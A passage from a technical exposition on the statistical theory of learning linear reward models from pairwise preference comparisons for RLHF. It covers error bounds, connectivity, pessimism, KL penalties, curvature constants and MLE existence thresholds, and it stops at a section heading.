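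The gap exists because the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality is exact only when z points in the same direction as ΣΔ. The noise in the votes determines the direction of Δ, so in 2048 dimensions, a pair picked without knowing the noise will hardly ever have a z that lines up with ΣΔ. By large-sample theory, when rewards are nearly equal, the error on such a pair has variance 4zᵀΣ⁻¹z/n, or 4d/n for a typical pair.

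After 33,000 comparisons with 2048 features, the typical error is 0.5, while the worst-case bound for a pair with the same coverage is 22.6. Lowering that bound to 0.5 would take about 67 million comparisons.

Whether the typical or the worst-case error applies depends on how the new pair came about. If someone fixes a million typical pairs in advance, a standard bound for normal errors puts the largest error among them at about 2.7 on average. This is five times the typical error but far below the worst case of 22.6. A search that adjusts the response to raise its estimated reward moves towards features that θ̂ overrates, so its error can approach the worst case, to the extent that real text can produce those features.

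The estimate also has a larger error on new pairs from the same source than on the compared pairs, because it has partly adapted to the compared ones. In linear regression with n comparisons and d normally distributed features, the squared error is larger by a factor of n/(n − d − 1). The increase is 7% with 16 comparisons per feature and 69% with 10,000 comparisons and 4,096 features.

### When is the estimated order right?

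Many uses of a reward model need only the order of two responses. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, observe that this order is right whenever the estimation error is smaller than the *margin*, the size of the true reward difference between the two responses, because the estimated difference then has the same sign as the true one. The order can also be right when the error is larger than the margin, since a large error in the right direction only exaggerates the difference.

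The table shows what this means for a typical pair when errors are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, as they are after 33,000 comparisons with 2048 features. The last column uses the large-sample formula to give the number of comparisons needed for a 95% chance of the right order.

| True margin | Chance that one vote favours the better response | Chance that the estimate ranks it first | Comparisons for 95% |
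|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 58% | 2,200,000 |
| 0.25 | 56% | 69% | 355,000 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 84% | 89,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 98% | 22,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the data needed. Near-ties are therefore very expensive to rank, although getting one wrong also costs little reward.

Pukdee and colleagues turn the observation into a bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the estimate puts in the true order. Pick any threshold k. The estimate can misrank a pair only if its margin is below k or its error is at least k. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs with an error of at least k is no more than the mean squared error divided by k². Hence

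accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with margin at least k) − (mean squared error on test pairs)/k²

If every margin is at least 1 and the root mean square error is 0.5, the bound guarantees that at least 75% of pairs are ranked correctly. The table suggests about 98%, so the bound is loose.

#### Connectivity

The bound depends on the error on the test pairs, but the semi-norm measures the error on the training pairs. Pukdee and colleagues connect the two with the connectivity degree, λ_conn. For any two reward functions in the model class, we can compute the ratio of their mean squared disagreement on the training pairs to their mean squared disagreement on the test pairs, and λ_conn is the smallest such ratio. If λ_conn is low, some two reward functions disagree much less on the training pairs than on the test pairs. For test pairs made of two independently drawn responses, the paper's main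 definition uses a variance in the denominator, which only changes the scale by a factor of 2.

For linear rewards, the difference between two reward functions is itself linear, and the definition becomes

λ_conn = min over w of (wᵀΣw)/(wᵀΣ_test w)

where Σ_test is the covariance of the feature differences on the test pairs. This is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_test^(−1/2) Σ Σ_test^(−1/2). If Σ_test is the identity, it reduces to λ_min. For items with one score each and a uniform test distribution, it is proportional to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian, which also appears in the bounds of Shah and colleagues.

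The squared error on the test pairs is at most the squared semi-norm error divided by λ_conn, so the upper bound from the previous section becomes d/(γ²nλ_conn). The paper's theorem covers any bounded class of reward functions, including neural networks, but its bound on the squared error shrinks more slowly, at about 1/√n for standard classes.

λ_conn is a smallest eigenvalue, so it again describes the worst case. In the chain of 100 items, tested on all 4,950 pairs, λ_conn is about 0.0005, so the squared error on the test pairs could be about 2,000 times the squared error on neighbouring pairs. On average it is only 34 times as large, because most of the error does not lie in the worst direction.

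Pukdee and colleagues found the same asymmetry in synthetic experiments. They trained small neural networks to score 16 items and varied how they drew the rejected response in each comparison. Connectivity ranged from about 4, when they drew it almost uniformly, to 0.006, when they drew mostly high-scoring items. Accuracy was poor when connectivity was low and not always good when it was high. In a separate test, they replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widened the smallest margins. This raised accuracy most when data were scarce and on pairs that had been nearly tied.

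#### A test on four preference data sets

Pukdee and colleagues also trained linear reward models on real data, using frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 10,000 pairs from each of four preference data sets. They tested every model on the same UltraFeedback test set, with its labels replaced by the choices of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model from a larger project. The figures are averages over five random seeds.

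| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity to the test set (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Neither margin nor connectivity alone explains the accuracy ranking. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF gave larger margins than SHP but lower accuracy. SHP had the highest connectivity, but UltraFeedback gave a more accurate model. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that good generalization needs both large margins and high connectivity. They attribute the low connectivity of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF to a difference in subject, since these datasets emphasize safety while UltraFeedback covers general instructions.

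The pattern fits the theory, but four data sets are too few to distinguish the two explanations from others. The theorem uses the true reward's margin on the test pairs, which is the same for all four models, while the table reports the margins that the trained models assign. Doubling a model's weights doubles its learned margin without changing any ranking. A margin of 10 would also imply a preference probability above 99.99% under Bradley-Terry, far more confidence than an accuracy of 74% to 82% supports. The learned margins therefore probably reflect how much each model's weights grew in training as well as how distinct the responses were.

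The connectivity figures are also hard to interpret in absolute terms. A distribution's connectivity to itself is 1, yet UltraFeedback's measured connectivity to its own test set is 0.0009. Part of this gap may come from noise in estimating thousands of eigenvalues from 10,000 pairs. Dividing an error bound by such a small number gives no useful guarantee for any of the four models, so connectivity serves here as a relative indicator.

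The annotators behind the four data sets may also have had different preferences. The theory assumes that the training votes and the test labels share one θ*. If safety annotators weigh refusals differently from the Skywork model, a model trained on their votes will mispredict test labels no matter how well its training pairs cover the test set.

### Why the highest estimated reward can be a bad choice

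A *policy* is a rule that picks a response for each prompt. The *greedy* policy picks the response with the highest estimated reward. Its *loss* is how far its average true reward falls below that of always picking the best response.

Let a* be the best response to a prompt and â the greedy choice, which is the response with the highest estimated reward. The loss from choosing â is at most the amount by which the estimate understates a*'s advantage over â. This amount is small if the data cover that pair well. But â depends on the estimate, and responses with overestimated rewards are more likely to be chosen. Covering a* well is therefore not enough, because a poorly covered response can receive a higher estimated reward by chance.

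Theorem 3.9 of Zhu and colleagues gives an example in which this happens no matter how many comparisons there are. The example has one prompt and four responses, with θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward if a₂ beats a₃ (large n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

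Annotators compare a₁ with a₂ in n − 1 of the n comparisons, and a₂ with a₃ once. The feature difference between a₁ and a₂ is (0, 1, 0), so the n − 1 votes determine θ₂ precisely. The difference between a₂ and a₃ is (1, 0, 0), so only one vote gives information about θ₁.

The worse response, a₂, wins that vote with probability σ(−1) ≈ 27%. If it does, no other vote offsets the result, so only the parameter set limits how large θ̂₁ can be. Here the parameter set contains the vectors in the ball of radius B = 2 whose entries sum to zero, so for large n the MLE is about (1.36, 0.1, −1.46). The greedy policy then picks a₁, whose true reward is 1 below that of a₄. If a₃ wins the vote instead, θ̂₁ is negative, and the greedy policy picks a₄ once θ̂₂ is reliably positive.

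More comparisons of a₁ with a₂ never correct the error in θ₁, so the expected loss levels off at about 0.27. The theorem states a weaker lower bound of 0.1 for every n > 1. This error has little effect on the semi-norm. The error in θ₁ is 2.36, but its square has weight 1/n in the squared semi-norm, so at 10,000 comparisons it adds only 0.0006.

Zhu and colleagues link this failure to reward over-optimization, in which the true reward first rises and then falls as developers train a policy against a learned reward model. The example shows one way this can happen. More votes on the neglected pair would fix the failure (see the section on choosing comparisons).

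### Pessimism

When the data are already fixed, Zhu and colleagues propose judging each policy by the lowest value it could plausibly have. Their *pessimistic MLE* works in three steps:

1. Compute the MLE and a radius f from their Lemma 3.1, so that with probability at least 1 − δ the true parameter lies within f of θ̂ in the norm defined by Σ + λI.
2. For each policy π, find its lowest average reward over all the parameters in Θ within that radius.
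3. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

Write φ̄ for the average feature vector of the responses that π picks, and v for a fixed reference vector. Ignoring the boundary of Θ, the pessimistic value is

(φ̄ − v)·θ̂ − f ‖φ̄ − v‖_(Σ+λI)⁻¹

The first term is the estimated reward relative to the reference, and the second is a penalty for poor coverage. Subtracting v changes the penalty but not the true or estimated rankings.

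The guarantee, Theorem 3.2, follows in a few lines. Suppose θ* lies within the radius, as it does with probability at least 1 − δ. The pessimistic value of any policy is then no higher than its true value. In particular, the chosen policy is at least as good as its pessimistic value, which is at least the pessimistic value of the best policy π*. So the loss is at most the gap between the true and pessimistic values of π*, and that gap is at most twice its penalty:

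loss ≤ 2f ‖φ̄* − v‖_(Σ+λI)⁻¹

where φ̄* is the average feature vector of the best responses. The errors on every other policy have dropped out, so the data need to cover only the best one. The same argument works with any other policy in place of π*, so the pessimistic choice competes with every policy that the data cover well.

In the four-response example with v = 0, the feature vector of a₃, the coverage factor of a₄ is √(n/(n − 1)), or about 1, so its penalty shrinks like 1/√n. (The paper omits the square root.) The coverage factor of a₁ and a₂ is about √n, which cancels the decrease in f, so their penalties stay large. With high probability the method avoids both. It chooses a₃ at first, which gives up only 0.1 in reward, and switches to a₄ once the penalty on a₄ falls below 0.1.

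#### The choice of reference vector

This success depends on v more than the theorem might suggest. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. In their example, that is the vector of a₂, which takes part in all n comparisons. With this v, a₁ and a₂ have small penalties, while a₃ and a₄ have large ones that do not shrink, so the method picks a₁ or a₂ at every sample size and loses at least 1.

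The theorem still holds, because with this reference the coverage factor of a₄ grows like √n and the bound gives no useful guarantee. The data contain two well-understood groups, {a₁, a₂} and {a₃, a₄}, joined by one vote, and no method can tell from that vote which group is better. Pessimism keeps the choice in the group that contains the reference. This helps when the designer has an independent reason to trust the reference, for example because it comes from an existing model whose answers are known to be acceptable.

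#### Is the rate optimal?

If the coverage factor ‖φ̄* − v‖_Σ⁻¹ is at most Λ, the pessimistic policy has a loss of at most Λ√(d/n), up to constants and the factor 1/γ. Zhu and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.10 that no other method improves on this rate in the worst case.

The proof divides the d features among d/3 prompts with three responses each. The task at every prompt is to decide whether a₁ or a₂ is better, and annotators compare each of them with a₃, whose features are all zero. Each prompt receives 3n/d comparisons, but only a fraction 2/Λ² of them involve a₁. Those 6n/(dΛ²) comparisons are too few to reliably detect a reward difference much smaller than Λ√(d/n). If the rewards of a₁ and a₂ differ by about Λ√(d/n), every method picks the wrong response at a constant fraction of the prompts.

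The theorem requires n to be at least of order dΛ². But the proof uses a ball of radius 1, and the candidate parameters fit inside it only when n is of order d²Λ², which is similar to the condition for the lower bound on estimation error.

The rate has the same √(d/n) form as the rate for a typical pair, but Λ can contain another factor of √d. For a single prompt, a response that differs from the reference about as much as the compared pairs differ has a coverage factor near √d, so the bound is again of order d/√n. Over many prompts, φ̄* averages feature vectors that point in different directions and can largely cancel. In the lower-bound construction, each prompt has a coverage factor that grows with √d, yet the average over prompts stays below Λ. A small Λ is therefore more plausible for average performance over varied prompts than for every prompt separately.

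### Policies that stay close to a reference

Computing the pessimistic policy is difficult for a language model. RLHF usually fine-tunes the model to maximize

average reward − (1/η) × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the model before this training and KL(π, π₀) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of π from π₀. A small η keeps the policy close to π₀. Zhu and colleagues offer their analysis as a rationale for such penalties, since they keep the policy near responses that the data cover.

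Later work found that the penalty can make explicit pessimism unnecessary. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyse the policy that treats the estimated reward as true and maximizes the penalized objective. When the data are collected in advance and cover a single good policy, they report that a loss of ε requires a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε, whereas the rate of Zhu and colleagues implies 1/ε².

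Two properties of the penalized problem explain the improvement. The best policy for a reward r gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(a|s) exp(ηr(s, a)). Wu and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, this probability is within a factor of e^η of π₀(a|s). An overrated response can therefore gain only a limited amount of probability, and data that cover π₀ also cover every policy the method might choose.

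The policy also changes smoothly with the estimate. Its loss in the penalized objective equals (1/η) times its KL divergence from the best penalized policy. For small errors, this is about η/2 times the variance of the reward error across responses. The loss is therefore proportional to the squared estimation error, which shrinks like d/n. A greedy choice without the penalty can lose an amount proportional to the unsquared error. If the compared pairs come from π₀ and the root mean square error in their reward differences is 0.5, the variance is 0.125 and the loss at η = 1 is about 0.06.

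These rates apply to different losses. The faster one is for the loss relative to the best *penalized* policy, which gives up some reward to stay near π₀. In the four-response example with a uniform π₀ and η = 1, the best penalized policy has an average reward of −0.22, while a₄ has a reward of 0.1.

The penalty does not remove the need for coverage either. If a₂ wins its single vote in that example, the estimated policy still puts about 80% of its probability on a₁ and a₂, and its loss in the penalized objective is about 0.60 however large n becomes. This is consistent with the theory, because the best penalized policy puts probability on all four responses and the data barely connect the two groups.

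The guarantee also weakens quickly as the penalty is relaxed. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, study a learner that collects feedback as it acts. When the learner observes rewards directly, their bound on its total loss over T rounds is proportional to

ηe^(2η) × log T × log(NT/δ)

where N is the number of candidate reward functions. They extend the analysis to Bradley-Terry votes. Unlike earlier bounds, this one does not contain the eluder dimension, a measure of how long a class of functions can keep producing surprises. For linear rewards the number of features still enters through log N, since a fine grid of parameters in d dimensions has a log-size proportional to d. The factor ηe^(2η) is about 7 at η = 1 and about 110,000 at η = 5. Wang and colleagues accordingly find that methods with an explicit bonus for uncertain responses have the better guarantee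 when the penalty is weak.

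## When does the d/n rate mislead?

The bound d/(γ²n) also depends on the curvature constant γ, which can matter more than d or n. When some rewards differ widely, γ is tiny and the bound greatly overstates the data needed. The large-sample formula 4d/n, by contrast, understates the error when there are only a few comparisons per feature.

### When rewards differ widely

γ is 0.197 if compared rewards can differ by at most 1, and 0.0066 if they can differ by up to 5. The bound on the number of comparisons is proportional to 1/γ², so it is about 875 times as large in the second case. For 2048 features and a root mean square error of 0.5, it rises from 212,000 comparisons to 185 million.

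A reward difference of 5 means that annotators prefer one response 99.3% of the time, which is plausible when a good answer is compared with gibberish. In *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured a 1/γ of about 172 (±85) while training a linear reward model on 4096 features from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This value corresponds to a largest reward difference of about 5.1.

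Part of the increase is real, because a vote with a nearly certain outcome carries little information. Sixteen annotators will all pick the same response about 90% of the time at a reward difference of 5, and almost certainly at a difference of 10. In the one-feature design, a weight estimated from m votes has a variance of about 1/(ms), where s is the slope of the logistic function at the true reward difference. The variance is 4/m for nearly equal rewards, 5/m for a difference of 1 and 150/m for a difference of 5, so a standard error of 0.5 takes 16, 20 or 600 votes respectively.

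So moving from a difference of 1 to a difference of 5 multiplies the data needed by about 30. The other factor of 30 comes from the proof, which bounds the noise and the curvature separately. It assumes a noise variance of 1/4, which is right for a coin toss, and a curvature of γ, which is right for the most lopsided pair. No pair has both, because the variance of a vote and the curvature (the slope of the logistic function) are both p(1 − p), so lopsided pairs have little noise as well as little curvature.

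Large-sample theory accounts for this because the Fisher information weights each pair by its slope. The information is therefore at least γΣ, and the expected squared semi-norm error is at most about d/(γn). If every compared pair differed in reward by 5, 2048 features would need about 1.2 million comparisons.

Even a single factor of 1/γ is realistic only when lopsided pairs dominate. If the reward differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of √5 ≈ 2.24, about 2.5% of pairs differ by more than 5, but the average slope is 0.141 and the error is about 7.1d/n. The bound with γ set for a difference of 5 is 22,600d/n. The lopsided pairs do little harm because other pairs cover the same directions. They matter for a feature that varies only in lopsided pairs, such as an indicator for gibberish. The estimate of that feature's weight will be poor, but the model will still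 rank gibberish lower whether it estimates the difference as 4 or 7.

Bong and Rinaldo give an example from ranking in which scores run evenly from −B to B and judges compare only items that are close in rank. At B = 2.5, the best and worst items differ in score by 5, and the bound of Shah and colleagues contains a factor of e^(4B) ≈ 22,000, even though no judge compares that pair. If the compared items are at most a tenth of the ranking apart, Bong and Rinaldo's bound has a factor of about 2.7 instead. In their simulations with 100 items, the measured error rose far more slowly with B than Shah and colleagues' bound.

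#### Local norms

A proof can keep noise and curvature together by measuring the error with a *local norm*, which weights each pair by its slope at the true parameter:

H = (1/n) ∑ᵢ σ′(θ*·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

This is the Fisher information. Take H to be invertible and measure the noise in the gradient g by H⁻¹. Each vote has a noise variance equal to its slope, so

E‖g‖²_H⁻¹ = (1/n²) ∑ᵢ σ′(θ*·xᵢ) xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ = trace(H⁻¹H)/n = d/n

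The constant γ has dropped out. The proof still needs a lower bound on the curvature between θ* and θ̂, and here it uses a property called *self-concordance*. The derivative of the slope σ′ is never larger in size than σ′ itself, so changing a reward difference by t changes the slope by a factor of at most e^|t|. Let t be the largest error in the reward difference of any compared pair. Adding up the curvature along the path from θ* to θ̂ gives

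ℓ(θ̂) ≥ ℓ(θ*) + g·Δ + c(t)‖Δ‖²_H, where c(t) = (e^−t + t − 1)/t²

The remaining steps follow the basic derivation and bound the squared local error by ‖g‖²_H⁻¹/c(t)². The factor c(t) is close to 1/2 for small errors and close to 1/t for large ones, so it falls in inverse proportion to the range of rewards, whereas γ falls exponentially. Since H is at least γΣ, converting back to the semi-norm introduces one factor of 1/γ.

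The new bound still has large constants. If reward differences can reach 5, the error t can be as large as 10, and the new bound is about 18,600d/n, only slightly below the old 22,600d/n. If reward differences can reach 10, the new bound is about 50 times smaller than the old one. Once every error is below 1, the new bound for differences up to 5 improves to about 1,100d/n, while the worst case in large-sample theory is 150d/n.

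Faury and colleagues brought local norms to logistic bandits in 2020, and Li and colleagues later applied them to RLHF. Li and colleagues' estimator processes each comparison once, taking a step scaled by the inverse of the local matrix accumulated so far. Ignoring logarithms, their bound on the squared error has a factor of 1/γ, compared with 1/γ² in the bound of Zhu and colleagues.

Li and colleagues present this as an improvement on the MLE, but they are comparing bounds. In the derivation above, which concerns the MLE itself, the factor 1/γ also appears only once. In their experiment with 30,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, the one-pass method reached a lower loss faster than an MLE trained by stochastic gradient descent. The gap narrowed when both used Adam, a more sophisticated optimizer. Since both methods are designed to fit the same votes under the same model, the experiment probably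 shows faster optimization more than better use of the data.

#### Can the last factor go too?

The range of rewards stops being a problem if the goal is to predict votes. A small error in a reward difference changes the predicted probability by about that error times the slope of the logistic function. The slope is close to zero when one response almost always wins, so errors on those pairs have little effect. The slope is never more than 1/4, so the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities is at most about a quarter of the squared local error, or d/(4n) in large samples. With 33,000 comparisons and 2048 features, the typical error is at most about 12.5 percentage points for any range of rewards.

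Li and colleagues believe that the exponential factor must remain when the loss is measured in rewards, even for a learner that chooses which responses to compare. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) instead call the factor "an artifact of loose analysis" and remove it from the leading term for such a learner. Their analysis treats an initial warm-up phase separately.

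Lee and colleagues' result is plausible for such a learner. Once its errors are small, the learner can misrank only near-ties, and votes on near-ties are the most informative. With a fixed data set, a sharper proof cannot always remove the 1/γ factor. If only lopsided pairs contain information about a weight that matters, the large-sample variance of that weight's estimate contains 1/γ.

Some recent bounds still include one such factor. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) analyses a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its bound on the squared error is proportional to e^Rmax, where Rmax limits the rewards. *Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) allows cyclic preferences, and its faster regret bound for greedy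 sampling contains one factor of 1/γ.

#### Predictors outside the linear class

A *mixture predictor* also avoids the exponential factor when predicting votes. It keeps every parameter in Θ instead of choosing one, weights each by the likelihood of the votes so far, and predicts the next vote with the weighted average of σ(θ·x). Foster and colleagues analysed these predictors for logistic regression in 2018. Statisticians call them *improper* because the average of several logistic functions is generally not a logistic function of any single θ·x.

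The guarantee has a short proof when Θ is convex. Let R be the largest reward difference that Θ allows, and consider the parameters (1 − a)θ* + aθ, with θ anywhere in Θ. They fill a fraction a^d of Θ's volume, and their reward differences are within 2aR of the true ones. The log-loss on a vote changes by at most 1 when the reward difference changes by 1. The mixture's total log-loss over n votes therefore exceeds that of θ* by at most d log(1/a) + 2aRn. Choosing a = d/(2Rn) gives an average excess of

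(d/n)(1 + log(2Rn/d))

This bound depends on the range R only through a logarithm. At 100 comparisons per feature, increasing R from 1 to 5 raises the bound from 0.063 to 0.079.

The drawback is that the mixture does not provide a reward. Suppose there is one feature, and its weight is equally likely to be 1 or 5. For three responses with feature values 0, 1 and 2, the mixture gives log-odds of 1.83 that the second is preferred to the first, and the same for the third over the second. If these log-odds were differences between scores, the log-odds for the third over the first would be 3.67, but the mixture gives 2.76. A developer can use the mixture to predict votes, but needs something else to produce scores for training a policy.

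### When there are few comparisons per feature

The unconstrained MLE may not exist when there are few comparisons per feature, even if every vote is a coin toss. A set of votes is *separable* if some θ gives the winner the higher reward in every comparison. In that case, no finite θ fits best. In the 1960s, Thomas Cover found a formula for how often random votes are separable. Suppose the feature differences are in general position, meaning any d of them are linearly independent. Let C(n, d) be how many of the 2ⁿ possible vote patterns can be reproduced by some θ.

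Now add one more comparison. Each reproducible pattern extends in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some θ that reproduces it also makes the new pair a tie. Such parameters lie in a space of d − 1 dimensions, so there are C(n, d − 1) patterns of this kind. Hence C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1). A single comparison has two reproducible patterns, and the solution is

C(n, d) = 2 ∑ₖ (n − 1 choose k), for k from 0 to d − 1

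If the votes are coin tosses, every pattern is equally likely, so the probability that the votes are separable is the number of separable patterns divided by 2ⁿ. This equals the chance that n − 1 coin tosses produce at most d − 1 heads. At n = 2d it is exactly one half, by symmetry. With 2,048 features, half of all vote patterns on 4,096 comparisons are therefore separable. The share falls abruptly, from 99.9% at 3,900 comparisons to 0.1% at 4,300.

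With fewer than two comparisons per feature, perfect training accuracy is not evidence of learning. Li and colleagues' experiment used 6,400 actively chosen comparisons for 4,096 features, or about 1.6 per feature. At that ratio, a linear model can fit almost any pattern of votes.

#### The threshold when votes carry a signal

Real votes depend on the features, which makes them easier to separate. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, found the exact threshold for normally distributed features. It depends on the true parameter only through the standard deviation τ of the true reward differences. (They write γ for this quantity and κ for d/n, while Li and colleagues write κ for 1/γ.)

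To state the threshold, let X and Z be independent standard normal variables. Let Y be 1 with probability σ(τX) and −1 otherwise, and let V = XY. As n and d grow in proportion, the chance that the MLE exists tends to one if d/n is below

h(τ) = min over t of E[max(tV − Z, 0)²]

and to zero if d/n is above it. When τ = 0, the expectation is (1 + t²)/2, whose minimum is 1/2, so the formula agrees with Cover's. The proof rotates the features so that only one coordinate affects the votes. The others are pure noise, and the question becomes whether a random subspace meets a certain cone. The table evaluates h for several values of τ.

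| Standard deviation τ of true reward differences | Comparisons per feature at the threshold | Comparisons for 2048 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4,100 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 4,700 |
| 2.24 | 3.1 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 11,100 |

Candès and Sur tested the theory on simulated data sets with 4,000 observations, and the observed boundary closely matched the predicted curve. The theory assumes normally distributed features, which language-model features are not, but *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the phase transition to elliptical distributions, which can have heavier tails, and to other models of binary choice.

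The threshold may explain the large learned margins in Pukdee and colleagues' experiment, which had 2.4 comparisons per feature. According to the formula, votes at that ratio are separable if τ is above about 1.3. The weights then grow throughout training unless a penalty limits them.

#### Inflated estimates

Above the threshold the MLE exists, but it can still be far from what large-sample theory predicts. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 observations of 800 independent normal features, with τ² = 5. This gives five observations per feature, which textbooks often treat as adequate. The estimated weights were about 1.5 times too large on average, and their standard deviation was 4.75, whereas the inverse Fisher information gives 2.66.

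The fit inflates reward differences because it absorbs some of the noise in the votes, which makes them look more predictable than they are. For example, a pair with a true reward difference of 2 has a win probability of 88%, but if the fit inflates the difference by a factor of 1.5, to 3, the model predicts 95%.

These figures imply a root mean square error of about 2.4 in the reward differences of new pairs, twice the 1.2 that large-sample theory predicts. Rankings are affected much less, because multiplying every weight by 1.5 does not change the order. The estimate would rank about 82% of new pairs correctly, compared with a predicted 84%.

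The scale matters more when developers train a policy with a KL penalty, because multiplying the reward by 1.5 has the same effect as dividing the penalty by 1.5. Inflation also raises the measured value of 1/γ. If the largest estimated difference in Li and colleagues' model, 5.1, were 1.5 times too large, the true difference would be 3.4, and 1/γ would be about 32 instead of 172.

Tests of individual features become unreliable too. In the same setting, a standard likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis 10.8% of the time, and at the 0.1% level it did so six times as often as it should. A researcher using this test to check whether annotators reward length would too often find an effect where none exists.

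For nearly equal rewards, the formula 4d/n gives a mean squared error on new pairs of 0.25 at 16 comparisons per feature. Solving the equations of the fixed-ratio theory numerically gives about 0.30. Reaching 0.25 would take about 19 comparisons per feature, or 39,000 for 2048 features instead of 33,000. The formula is a reasonable guide at 16 comparisons per feature, but not at five or fewer.

#### Norm bounds and ridge penalties

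Sur and Candès propose estimating the signal strength from the data and using it to correct the inference. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) points out that such corrections fail when the MLE does not exist, because the equations they rely on no longer have a unique solution. In that case, the estimator needs a constraint or a penalty.

If Θ is a ball of radius B, the estimate always exists. When the votes are separable, it lies on the surface of the ball, because any estimate inside could be improved by moving it outwards. Its length is therefore B, whatever the true length. The votes determine only its direction, and the designer's choice of B sets the scale of the rewards.

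Adding a *ridge penalty*, (λ/2)‖θ‖², to the log-loss also keeps the estimate finite. Each positive λ gives the same estimate as some radius B. This λ changes the estimate, unlike the λ in Zhu and colleagues' lemma, which only changes how they measure the error.

A rough calculation shows what the penalty can achieve. Suppose τ = 1 and the weights are spread evenly over all directions. Near a tie, each vote then acts like a measurement of the reward difference with a noise variance v of about 5. For normal features and the best choice of λ, the theory of ridge regression gives a mean squared error M on new pairs that solves

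1/M = 1/τ² + (n/d)/(v + M)

At two comparisons per feature, the unpenalized MLE does not exist. The penalized estimate has an error M of about 0.74, compared with 1 for predicting a tie for every pair, and it ranks about 67% of new pairs correctly. At 16 comparisons per feature, M falls to 0.25 and the accuracy rises to about 83%.

The penalty therefore makes learning possible below the threshold, but the estimate remains poor. The penalty also shrinks the rewards, so the model is underconfident if λ is too large. Developers can choose the λ that minimizes log-loss on held-out votes. Held-out accuracy is less suitable because it does not change with the scale of the rewards.

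#### Reward models in this regime

Researchers do not yet seem to have worked out the fixed-ratio theory for reward models specifically. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proves that, as n grows with the number of features held fixed, an estimated linear reward is approximately normal, with variance given by the inverse Fisher information. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) lets the number of compared subjects grow and notes that its model is a form of logistic regression. The related work it cites on logistic regression lets the number of features grow, but more slowly than the number of observations.

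The existing theory covers part of the problem, since Candès and Sur treat models without an intercept, and linear reward models have none. At five comparisons per feature and τ² = 5, their figures suggest that confidence intervals based on the inverse Fisher information would be a little over half as wide as they should be, and centred on inflated rewards. Corrections based on this theory work only if real feature differences are close enough to normal, which one could test by training on subsets of a large preference data set and comparing the inflation with the theory's prediction.

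## Does the parameter set have to be convex?

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Most papers choose a convex parameter set Θ, such as the ball with a sum-to-zero constraint that Zhu and colleagues use. A set of two separate points is not convex, and neither is the set of vectors with at most one nonzero entry, since the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has two nonzero entries. Convexity of Θ makes the MLE easier to compute, but the d/n rate holds without it when the model is correct. When the model is wrong, a non-convex set can slow the rate from 1/n to 1/√n.

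The log-loss is a convex function of θ whatever the shape of Θ, because linear rewards ensure that its second derivative is never negative in any direction. The designer decides whether Θ itself is convex.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) distinguishes a convex class of functions from a function that is convex in its parameters. For linear rewards, averaging two parameter vectors averages the two reward functions, so a convex Θ gives a convex class of rewards. But the average of two neural networks' outputs is usually not the output of any network of the same size, so the class of networks of that size is generally non-convex, even if the weights can take any value.

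### Computing the estimate

When both the loss and Θ are convex, every local minimum is a global one. Suppose some θ′ in Θ has a lower loss than θ. The segment from θ to θ′ lies in Θ because Θ is convex, and every point on it after θ has a lower loss than θ because the loss is convex. Θ therefore contains points with lower loss arbitrarily close to θ, so θ cannot be a local minimum.

When the set is not convex, a search can stop at a vector that is not the best one. Suppose the designer fits the twelve votes from the first section with only one nonzero weight allowed. The best choice is (1.10, 0, 0), with a loss of 0.606. But a search that starts with a positive weight on length ends at (0, 0.51, 0), where the loss is 0.672. It stops there because changing the weight on length raises the loss, and the set contains no nearby vectors with a different nonzero weight.

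Convexity also makes projection well defined. A common way to compute a constrained MLE is to take gradient steps, moving to the nearest point of Θ after each one. If Θ is closed and convex, there is exactly one nearest point. For a ball, the projection shrinks any vector longer than B to length B. For Zhu and colleagues' set, it first subtracts the mean of the entries from each entry, then shrinks the result in the same way. If Θ contains only −1 and +1, the point 0 has two nearest points, and the algorithm needs an arbitrary rule to choose between them.

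### The rate when the model is correct

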